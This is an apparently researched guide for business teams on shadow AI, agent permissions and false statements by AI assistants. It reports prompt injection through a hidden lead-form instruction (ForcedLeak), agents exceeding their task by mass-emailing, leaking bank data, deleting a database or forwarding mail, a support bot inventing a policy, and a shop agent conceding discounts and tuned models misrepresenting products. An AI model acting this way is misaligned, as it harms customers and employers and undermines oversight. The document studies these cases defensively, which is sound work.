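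The reports establish that staff disclosed the material to OpenAI, which presumably retained it. They don't show that any outsider saw it or that it appeared in a model's answers, though people often retell the incident as a public leak of Samsung's code. Samsung had fewer choices than a firm has today, since OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise until that August. The meeting transcript is the part most relevant to business departments, because HR and finance teams also need minutes of confidential meetings.

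### IBM's breach studies

The most widely quoted figures on the harm from shadow AI come from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the interviews, and IBM sponsors the study and analyses and publishes the results. The latest edition covers 602 organisations worldwide that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM (2026)). Ponemon conducted 3,558 interviews, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026).

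Security incidents involving shadow AI affected 43% of these organisations, up from 20% a year earlier. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, up from $4.63 million. Of the shadow AI incidents, 49% led to data loss or compromise, 42% disrupted operations, and about one in five resulted in a regulatory fine.

Much of the rise in cost has little to do with shadow AI. The average cost of all breaches in the study rose by 12%, from $4.44 million to $4.99 million. If the average cost of breaches involving shadow AI had risen at the same rate, it would have been about $5.2 million in 2026, so the general increase accounts for roughly three quarters of the rise.

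The earlier edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), found that customers' personal information was compromised in 65% of breaches involving shadow AI, compared with 53% of all breaches. Intellectual property was compromised in 40%, compared with 33% of all breaches. Breaches involving shadow AI cost about $200,000 more than the average breach. Breaches at organisations with a lot of shadow AI cost $670,000 more than those at organisations with little or none, and IBM (2025) used this larger figure in its press release.

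In IBM's 2026 study, 68% of organisations had no finished AI governance policy, up from 63% in 2025. The share with no policy at all fell from 41% to 35%, but the share still writing one rose from 22% to 33%. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the US law firm Baker Donelson, seems to apply the 68% only to organisations that had an AI-related incident. This is probably a misreading, since IBM calculated the 2025 figure from every organisation in the study.

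ComplexDiscovery lists six controls that IBM measured in both years. Five became less common.

| Control | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| AI governance frameworks | 39% | 33% |
| Employee training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unsanctioned AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the AI fail) | 22% | 25% |

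These percentages probably make the controls look more common than they are. In 2025 IBM asked about audits for unsanctioned AI only in the 37% of organisations that had a finished policy. Of those, 34% ran such audits, which is about 13% of all the organisations in the study. If IBM asked the question the same way in 2026, the share fell to about 9%, and very few of these organisations were regularly looking for accounts like the sales assistant's personal one.

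### What the studies can't establish

Ponemon selected only organisations that had suffered a breach, so the 43% is not the share of all firms that have had a shadow AI incident. It also does not give the chance that a firm with shadow AI will have one, because calculating that would require counting the firms whose staff use unapproved tools without any incident. The study also leaves out small losses. The breaches in the 2025 edition ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records, so the loss of a list of 400 customers would have been too small to include.

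It is also unclear what respondents counted as an incident. The 2025 question was whether the organisation had "experienced a security incident involving shadow AI". An employee pasting data into a chatbot would count, and so would an attacker exploiting an AI tool that IT didn't know about. A firm deciding whether to block personal chatbots or secure the tools staff have connected to its systems can't tell from the 43% which problem is larger.

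The cost figures don't show that shadow AI makes breaches more expensive. A company with dozens of poorly documented systems is likely to have more shadow AI and also to take longer to deal with any breach. IBM looks at each cost factor in isolation and acknowledges that it left out variables that might explain the results. The lower costs at organisations that train their staff, about $192,000 below average in 2025, may also reflect better management generally.

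IBM describes the sample as nonstatistical, meaning that Ponemon did not select organisations at random, and says that margins of error can't be applied. It didn't test whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. It believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature privacy and security programmes, so policies and controls could be rarer elsewhere. The answers are self-reported, and the costs are extrapolated from respondents' estimates rather than taken from company accounts.

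Each year's study also uses different organisations, matched on characteristics such as industry and headcount. The 2026 group contained fewer companies with an approval process, but no company is known to have dropped its process since 2025. A difference of five or six percentage points could easily come from the choice of companies. The jump from 20% to 43% is harder to explain that way, and incidents probably did increase, because AI use was growing so fast. But some of the jump may come from organisations getting better at recognising such incidents, since 11% in 2025 were unsure whether they had had one.

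IBM sells products for the problems it measures. Its own summary of the latest findings, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), ends with links to its Guardium data security software. This is more a reason to be wary of which numbers IBM emphasises, such as the $670,000 in 2025, than to think Ponemon's interviews are unreliable.

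## AI agents that act with a department's permissions

A salesperson who pastes a customer list into a chatbot gives the vendor one copy. Connecting the chatbot to the customer database lets it fetch the list again later, including anything colleagues have added, and perhaps change it. Security specialists call the access granted by this kind of connection delegated access, and AI agents can do little without it.

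### What happens when an employee clicks "Allow"

Most business software handles delegated access through a standard called OAuth. For example, many firms connected Drift, a chat product for sales teams, to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an administrator clicks "Connect Account" in Drift, logs in to Salesforce and authorises the connection. Because the login happens on Salesforce's side, Drift never receives the password. Salesforce issues an access token, a string of characters that Drift stores and attaches to every request it makes.

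An access token often expires within hours, but the service usually issues a refresh token with it, which the tool can exchange for new access tokens without further approval. The connection keeps working after the administrator logs out, and can last for years after everyone has forgotten it. The tool can do whatever the employee could do, within the permissions on the consent screen. If a sales director with access to every account clicks "Allow" on a long list of permissions, the tool gets access to every account too.

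These screens are easy to click through. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes employees who give an AI assistant access to their email, calendar and files just as they would connect an app that logs their mileage. Heaton, a technology consultant, says nothing stops them in most Microsoft 365 setups.

More of these tools can now change things as well as read them. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which tools that take actions rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026. Two thirds of the tools were for software development, so the shift may be smaller in sales or HR.

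Delegated access carries two risks that pasting data does not. The agent can do damage inside the firm's systems, for example by deleting records or writing to customers. And anyone who steals the access token from the vendor can use it to get into those systems without the employee's password, and usually without the second login code that many firms require.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025 this happened to hundreds of firms at once. Drift's owner, Salesloft, hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant found that between March and June an intruder had got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores software code, and downloaded material from it. The intruder then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens Drift held for its customers.

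From August 8 to at least August 18, the intruder used those tokens to export large amounts of data from the customers' Salesforce systems, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The queries covered customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. The intruder then searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Researchers at Google, which owns Mandiant, concluded that the main aim was to collect credentials, which could give access to other systems.

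Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure is an upper range of exposure, not a count of confirmed thefts. The confirmed victims named in Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* include Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium, all cybersecurity companies that should be good at preventing breaches.

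The most detailed account from a victim is by Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on August 12 and, over the next few days, counted records and studied how the support team worked. On August 17 the intruder copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all.

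Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on August 20, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. This ended the intruder's access through those tokens, but the intruder had finished stealing Cloudflare's data on August 17. Cloudflare heard nothing until August 23. It then disabled Drift's user account, removed all Salesloft software, disconnected every other outside service from Salesforce and reconnected them with new credentials. Cloudflare's customers learned of the theft on September 2.

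Salesloft initially said the breach affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Customers who had connected other software with keys they managed themselves had to cancel those keys one by one. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Salesforce kept its connection to Drift disabled even after restoring Salesloft's other products.

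Elastic, a software company that also used Drift, was less exposed. Its Salesforce system was unaffected, and the intruder could have read only one mailbox and could not send email from it. A few emails in that mailbox contained credentials that might still have worked.

A token stolen from an ordinary calendar app would have worked the same way, because the breach did not depend on anything a language model did. But an AI tool becomes more useful with each system it can reach, so departments have a reason to give it more tokens than they would give a calendar app. The permissions also look wider than the job required, since a chatbot that takes enquiries from website visitors probably didn't need to export every support case.

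### Prompt injection

An outsider can sometimes misuse an agent's access without stealing a token. A language model receives the firm's instructions and the material it has to read as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts have authority. If a stranger's email contains an instruction to the AI, the model may carry it out. This is called prompt injection. A human assistant would know that a stranger who emails "send me your customer list" has no right to ask for it. A model often detects this too, but an attacker can try many wordings with little effort.

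Neely (2026), in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*, suggests asking, before an agent goes into use, what can reach it and whose authority it acts with. Nearly anyone can reach a sales agent, since sales teams publish forms and email addresses so that strangers will write to them.

Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work with customer records, had a flaw of this kind in 2025. Researchers at Noma Security found that someone could hide instructions in a web form that collects sales leads, and an agent processing the lead might follow them. SC Media reports that an attacker could have used the flaw to send data to an outside server, including email addresses, sales pipeline information and historical records. The flaw, which Noma named ForcedLeak, had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce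 AgentForce Exposed*.

Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had fixed the flaw by September 8 and that the details became public on September 25. Agentforce can now send output only to web addresses on an approved list. Salesforce also regained control of an expired web domain that attackers could have exploited. Firms that used Agentforce still had to check their existing leads for suspicious submissions.

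The approved list of web addresses limits where an agent can send data, but the agent may still obey a planted instruction, such as one to change a record inside Salesforce. Alon Tron of Noma told Dataconomy that the patches worked but that it was still difficult to get an AI to recognise a malicious prompt. Tron said Salesforce was working on the underlying problem.

### Mistakes without an attacker

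Agents also do harm when nobody is attacking them. Public evidence of this in business teams is limited and comes mostly from founders and executives describing their own mishaps.

In autumn 2026, a co-founder of the AI start-up Plato asked Dot, an OpenAI agent, to organise an office move. He gave it access to his mailbox and, when it asked him questions, told it to sort things out itself. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026) reports that within days Dot had sent about 300 emails to movers, insurers and building managers. It wrote to people three or four times in a row, asked whether a 9:00 meeting meant Pacific time, and told some of them unnecessary details about the others. The movers complained, and the co-founder ended up looking for new ones without Dot. OpenAI's documentation says an automatic review checks each email's recipient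 and content before it goes out. Most of the 300 emails would probably have looked acceptable individually, so this review was unlikely to catch the problem.

Another executive, Shane Mac, set up an agent to send him a monthly report on his personal bank accounts. He gave it read-only access and told it to report only to him, in a chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first run, it posted his balances and largest expenses in his company's "Exec-team" channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Heaton explains that Mac had connected Slack to a different agent, but all his agents shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to the agents sharing one cloud computer. Read-only access prevented the agent from moving money, but not from publishing what it read. The reverse mistake would put a company's data into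 somebody's private chats.

The best-known case of an AI agent deleting company data comes from engineering. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent in the coding tool Cursor that deleted a company's database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. A business agent with permission to delete customer records could presumably delete them just as quickly.

No one knows how often such things happen. Cawley (2026) reports a survey in which over half of UK firms said an AI agent had "gone rogue", but that could mean anything from a clumsy email to a lost database.

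### Teams of agents

A sales department might use one agent to research a prospect, another to write the email and a third to check it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the third agent makes this arrangement safer. The researchers set the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Anthropic model.

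In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program than when a single agent did. The test included 28 patients with sepsis, so the teams' programs missed about 16 or 17 more of them on average. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the remaining two.

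More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from how one agent behaves or how a team did on a different job.

The main explanation for the sepsis result is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often, because each agent kept to its own part. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to about 4 points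 once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The explanation fits the news recommender less well, because the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to write down what the whole system had to achieve on safety, and for one agent to become the safety lead, with authority to fix problems in any part of the work. Neither a group chat nor peer review between agents reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. An email-checking agent that sees one message at a time is more like these reviewers than like the safety lead.

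The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals, which is closer to what business departments do. The requests ranged from managing a car factory's waste to evading sanctions. With the older Claude Opus 4.1, an AI judge rated teams' proposals as less ethical than a single agent's, but rated them as more ethical than the single agent's when the team had an independent ethics lead. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most newer models.

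All the models were Anthropic's, and each software task forced a conflict between safety and a business goal, which routine sales work may not do. The remedy is also hard to reconcile with giving each agent as little access as possible, because the safety lead could change everything. For a team of agents that handles email, one compromise would be to let the safety lead block any message but not send messages itself.

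### Permissions for an email-drafting agent

Suppose a salesperson wants an agent to draft replies to customers who ask about renewing their contracts. The salesperson will read and send each draft. The agent needs much less access than a "connect your account" screen may request.

| Access | What the drafting task needs | What a broad connection may give |
|---|---|---|
| Reading email | The conversation with that customer | The whole mailbox |
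| Writing email | Saving drafts | Sending, moving and deleting emails too |
| Calendar | None | Every appointment |
| Files | The price list and reply templates | Every file the salesperson can open |
| Customer database | That customer's record, read-only | Every record the salesperson can see or change |
| Duration | The working day | Until someone revokes it |

Keeping to the middle column applies least privilege to an agent. It limits the harm a thief or a planted instruction can cause, and what the agent can do unprompted. For example, *OpenAIs KI-Agent versucht, Mails an Dritte weiterzuleiten* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent in training tried to forward emails to third parties when its task was only to create a document. An agent without permission to send email can't do this by email, whatever the cause.

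Software companies do not always offer such narrow permissions. In Gmail, for example, the standard permission for creating drafts also covers sending. Giving the agent its own account can get around this. *AI Bot Cuts School Email Volume 97% to One Daily Digest* (Cross, 2026) describes a parent in Seattle whose bot reads his mailbox and calendar but sends only from its own account, to a fixed list of people. A sales team could similarly forward renewal enquiries to a separate mailbox and connect the agent only to that mailbox. Narrow permissions don't help with the parent's remaining problems, which were errors that are easy to miss, such as a digest that left out a source without any notice.

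Least privilege takes time to set up and makes the agent somewhat less useful. Someone has to work out what access the agent needs, and an agent without access to old invoices can't answer a customer's question about one. The salesperson may then have to ask IT for more access, and delays like this lead departments to go around IT.

Making tokens expire sooner is simpler, but it would have done little to stop the Drift thief. Cloudflare now replaces the credentials of its connected services every week. Less than five days passed between the intruder's first login and the export, so a weekly change could easily have come too late, and an intruder still inside Drift's systems could have taken the new tokens too. Expiry is more useful against forgotten connections, such as an assistant that somebody tried and abandoned. However, employees have to log in again when tokens expire, and an agent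 that works overnight may stop until someone arrives in the morning.

Restricting where a token works would probably have helped more. Salesloft published the IP addresses that genuine Drift traffic came from, and the known attacks came from other addresses. If a firm had set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from the genuine addresses, the thief would have had to go through Drift's own servers. Employees would not notice such a rule until the vendor changed its addresses and the tool stopped working.

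Human approval makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, paying a refund or permanently deleting a record. An agent can save drafts and write summaries without approval. Reynar (2026), in *AI should earn the right to hit send*, proposes that staff approve every customer reply at first, then let the AI send the kinds of reply it keeps getting right. The post is on the website of a company that sells message-handling software, and it doesn't test the proposal. Still, separating replies by kind is sensible, because correct answers about opening hours are not evidence that the agent can handle refunds.

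Approving 60 replies a day at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, which many teams can spare. Keeping reviewers attentive may be harder, since someone who has approved 50 good drafts in a row will probably skim the next one. A daily limit on how many emails the agent can send to one person doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention, and it would have prevented most of the emails the movers received in the Plato case.

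Approval also works only if the agent cannot bypass it. An approval button in the vendor's product does not stop someone who has stolen the token, as the Drift thief did, and sends requests straight to Salesforce. The permissions an employee accepted when connecting the tool then determine what the thief can do.

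## Why customer-facing assistants and AI-written work contain false statements

Narrow permissions limit what an AI tool can do inside the firm's systems, but they hardly affect what it tells people. A customer-facing assistant is a chatbot, voice bot or messaging agent that answers customers in the firm's name. Even an assistant that can access only the help pages may promise a customer a refund that the firm doesn't give.

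### How an assistant arrives at a wrong answer

When no document covers a customer's question, the model may invent a plausible rule. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls this confabulation, citing the refund rule that Air Canada's chatbot made up, and distinguishes it from other false output such as a wrong number. Most people call all of these hallucination, but the distinction is useful because a customer service team can find and fill gaps in its help pages.

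Sometimes the help pages cover the question but the retrieval system fetches the wrong passage, such as last year's returns policy or the one for business customers. The model then accurately summarises the wrong rule. A more capable model might notice the date on the passage, but deleting the old policy is a more reliable fix.

The model can also give a wrong answer from a correct passage. For example, if the passage says customers have 30 days to return opened headphones and loyalty scheme members have 60, the model may leave out the exception for members or count the days from the wrong date.

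If a customer writes that she expects $80 back, the assistant may mistake her figure for the shop's and confirm $80 when the records show $60. It may also give in to argument, correctly refusing a refund twice but agreeing the third time, when the customer adds that someone at the shop has already approved it.

### Cursor's support bot

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the start-up Anysphere, found that the program logged them out when they switched between computers. When some asked customer support why, a bot replied in an email signed "Sam" and cited a new login policy that did not exist. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the email called the logouts "expected behavior" under this policy, and freeCodeCamp quotes it as describing "one device per subscription" as a security feature.

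The users had found a real fault. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes The Register's report that the logouts seem to have come from a timing error on slow connections. The company did not yet know about the error, so the bot's documents can't have explained it. A person who received several such complaints in a day might have suspected a bug, but the bot gave several users the same false explanation. The repetition probably made the explanation look more official.

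Users compared their experiences on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News, and some announced they were cancelling their subscriptions. The company took three hours to correct the story on Reddit, according to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, and by then it had spread. The number of people who actually cancelled is unclear. Cursor had reached $100 million in annual revenue, so the lost subscriptions may have mattered less than the embarrassment.

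Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised, said the company had refunded the developer who raised the problem, and announced that AI replies to support emails are now labelled. The label gives customers a reason to doubt a surprising reply, though it doesn't make the replies more accurate. Cursor's customers are programmers, who are unusually likely to suspect a bot and to discuss it online. A furniture shop's customers would be more likely to believe a false answer and go away, and the shop might never hear about it.

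### Tests of agents in sales and service

Researchers measure how often agents fail at this kind of work by testing them on invented customers and records. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) used two imaginary companies set up inside Salesforce, one selling to businesses and one to consumers, with about 84,000 records between them. It tested nine models on 19 kinds of task, such as assigning a support case to the right team or checking whether a sales quote broke a company rule, with 100 questions of each kind for each company. The researchers work for Salesforce, which sells agents for these jobs.

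In half of the tests, the question contained everything the agent needed. In the other half, another model played a user who gave out the information bit by bit, so the agent had to ask for the rest. The success rate of the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 58% to 30% at the consumer company and from 54% to 35% at the business one. (The drop the paper headlines, from 58% to 35%, combines one figure from each company.) In nine of the 20 Gemini failures that the researchers examined from the longer conversations, the agent had never obtained all the information it needed.

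Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better at following a set procedure (83% and 90%) than at finding and interpreting text such as help articles and call transcripts (35% and 36%). An assistant that answers refund questions mostly has to find and interpret text. But some of the text answers were scored by how many words they shared with a reference answer, so correct replies in different words lost marks.

*CRMArena-Pro* also tested whether agents refuse requests for other customers' details, internal sales figures or confidential rules. Under ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to decline such requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24% of them, but its success on two customer-facing tasks fell from 39% to 33%. GPT-4o mini had the highest refusal rate, 63%, which dropped to 48% in longer conversations. Least privilege is a better protection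 here than an instruction, because an assistant that can open only the logged-in customer's record can't reveal anyone else's.

These models are now old. Another family of tests has a longer history, which shows how much agents have improved and where they still fail. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) had a simulated customer ask an agent for something like an exchange or a flight change. The agent had a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records, and it passed if the database ended up in the right state. The retail part has 115 tasks (*CAST*, 2026). In 2024, GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks.

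Later versions of the tests are much easier for current models. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* lists a best score of 91.9% on retail support as of May 2026. In telecom support, where the agent must help customers fix their own phones, Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists a top score of 99.1%.

Agents do much worse when they have to find the policy first. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gave agents about 700 linked documents from a fictional financial company and asked them to handle customers' accounts. The best result was about 25.5%, and neither of the two ways of searching the documents solved the problem. Scores have since risen, but in October 2026 Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 model still scored only 38.1% on banking, compared with 94.7% on telecom, according to LLM Reference's *tau-bench*. A firm with hundreds of overlapping help pages should expect its assistant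 to perform more like the banking agent, even if the vendor advertises a high telecom score.

An agent can fail these tests without making a false statement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists incorrect information among the failures they reveal, along with broken policies, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests. The tests may also miss false statements, since an agent could misdescribe a warranty but process the exchange correctly, leaving the database in the right state. *J-tau* (2026) adds that some tasks are unsolvable or have no single right result, and that the way scores are combined makes some models look better than they are. Differences of a point or two among the top scores therefore mean little.

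### Why one success is not enough

A firm needs its assistant to give the right answer every time a customer asks, so Yao and colleagues also measured whether agents succeed repeatedly. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. These estimates are then averaged over all tasks. GPT-4o's pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%.

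If an agent has a 90% chance of success at each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. This is the lowest pass^8 for an average success rate of 90%. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth has the same average, but its pass^8 is 90%.

Real agents fall in between. On CAR-bench, another test of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 67% of tasks in a single try and on 58% three times in a row. If each attempt had an independent 67% chance of success, it would have succeeded three times in a row on only 30% of tasks, so most of its failures must have come from tasks it fails repeatedly. It succeeded three times in a row on 48% of the tasks that test for hallucination, compared with 80% of the basic tasks.

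A customer service team can catch consistent failures more easily than occasional ones. If the assistant always gets a question about opened headphones wrong, asking it once before launch will reveal the problem, but if it's wrong one time in fifty, a tester will probably see a correct answer and move on.

Even a low error rate produces many wrong answers when an assistant handles many chats. If it handles 20,000 a month and gives a wrong answer in 1% of them, that is 200 wrong answers a month. A manager who reads 100 randomly chosen chats each month would find one wrong answer on average, and none in more than a third of months. Whether 200 is tolerable depends on what the answers are about, because a wrong closing time annoys a customer but a wrong refund promise may cost the firm money.

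### Discounts from an AI shopkeeper

The best-documented case of customers talking an AI into exceptions comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The company let its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit.

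The customers, all Anthropic employees, persuaded Claudius to issue many discount codes, and it let other customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. When one employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed with the concern and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

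Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a longer trial with newer models and better tools. Anthropic added a second agent as Claudius's chief executive, and the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so they had replaced some of the discounts. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses.

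The chief executive also offered an employee a fixed price of $0.65 a pound for onions to be delivered in January. The agent had used the midpoint of its own estimate and planned to ask suppliers for exact quotes afterwards. It withdrew the offer after a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic found that set procedures helped more than supervision by another agent. It told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before replying to a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Discounts also fell, because of better prompts and because employees grew tired of asking. But when a new group of customers, reporters at The Wall Street Journal, took over a machine, they quickly manipulated it, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

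Most shoppers won't try as hard as Anthropic's employees, who were testing the agent for fun. But a shop has many more customers than Anthropic had testers, and any customer who finds a wording that works can post it online. Anthropic suspects that the models gave in because developers train them to be helpful. If so, training an assistant to be pleasant also makes it bad at refusing requests.

### Models tuned to win sales

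Marketing teams keep the wording that sells best. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a model learns from that choice. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote competing sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products. GPT-4o mini played twenty customers with different life stories, who chose between the pitches. One training method taught each model to imitate the winning pitches, and the other also taught it to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then compared new pitches with the original product descriptions and flagged misrepresentations, such as praise for the soft silicone of a watch case whose description did not mention silicone.

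El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods.

| Llama's training | Win rate above an even split | Pitches flagged as misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 2.28% |
| Imitating winning pitches | 6.3 percentage points | 2.41% |
| Also predicting customers' comments | 5.9 percentage points | 2.60% |

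The 14% is the relative rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. In two of El and Zou's three runs of the check, the rate was 2.54% both before and after this training. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more, from 0.91% to 1.43% with the imitation method, but its sales hardly improved.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons, which covered both models, both training methods and a second set of simulated customers. The largest increase was from 2.44% to 3.58%. El and Zou also asked people to choose between descriptions Llama wrote before and after training, and people chose the trained version's description 520 out of 925 times (56%). This suggests the gain in persuasiveness is real, though the participants spent no money and the test did not measure whether the descriptions misled them.

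The effect could be smaller in real campaigns. Someone who buys a silicone case and receives a plastic one can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented details. Most marketing teams also don't retrain models, but many send out several versions of an email and keep the one that gets the most clicks. If that version contains an invented detail, the detail will reach the whole list unless someone first checks the email against the product sheet.

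### Limits on what an assistant may say

The easiest way to prevent false statements is to add an instruction to the system prompt, such as "Never promise a refund that the policy does not allow." This probably helps somewhat, but the confidentiality test shows how unreliable such instructions can be. Limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model are more reliable, because a customer can't persuade the software to ignore them.

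| Error | Limit outside the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No document covers the question | If the search finds nothing relevant, send a fixed reply and pass the chat to a person | More work for staff |
| Retrieval fetches the wrong passage | Search only current documents, and show customers the source and its date | Someone has to keep the documents up to date |
| The passage is right but the answer is wrong | Show the approved text on refunds and warranties word for word | Stiffer answers, and customers must work out which rule applies |
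| The assistant treats a number from the chat as a price | Take prices from the price list and block messages with any other amount | The assistant can't discuss a competitor's offer |
| A customer talks the assistant into an exception | Set a maximum discount in the checkout system | Staff have to handle deserving cases |

None of these measures is complete. Search software nearly always returns something, so the team has to decide how relevant a passage must be before the assistant may use it. If the threshold is too high, the assistant will send customers to staff with questions it could have answered. A discount limit in the checkout doesn't stop the assistant from promising a bigger discount, and the firm then has to honour the promise or disappoint the customer.

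The first limit might have worked at Cursor. With no document about a one-device rule, the bot would have passed the question to a person. But if the search had returned a page about managing login sessions, the software might have classified it as relevant enough, and the model could have produced the same false answer from it.

### Deloitte Australia's report

AI puts false statements into documents as well as chats. In December 2024 an Australian government department commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules. The report cost A$440,000 (about US$290,000), according to Newsday (2025), and the department published it in July 2025. According to Paoli (2025), the report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

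Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. According to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to help analyse computer code, but Deloitte also used it to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case. Deloitte admitted that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department said that Deloitte had not disclosed this when it apologised. Deloitte also acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Its use of AI for the citations and case summary resembles the form of shadow AI in which staff use AI for a purpose that nobody approved.

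The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price, and Deloitte made a partial refund. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true if staff used AI only when preparing the report for publication. But readers can't check a claim against a book that doesn't exist, and the department wrote that the errors risked undermining the report's "substance and credibility". In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on apparently fabricated research in another Deloitte report, written for a government in Canada.

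### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Firms often respond to such cases by promising that a person will check the AI's output. Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer knows the subject, compares the output with its sources before anyone relies on it, and has the time and authority to reject it. Someone who approves a draft after reading it only for tone can easily miss false statements, because those written by language models usually read well.

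At least a few people at Deloitte presumably read the report before it went to the client. To find the invented books, they would have had to look up each reference, and checking 100 references at three minutes each takes five hours. Even that would not have caught every error. In an enquiry to the department, a journalist said the report had also cited a real article under the wrong title, in support of a point the article did not make. They would have had to read the article to notice.

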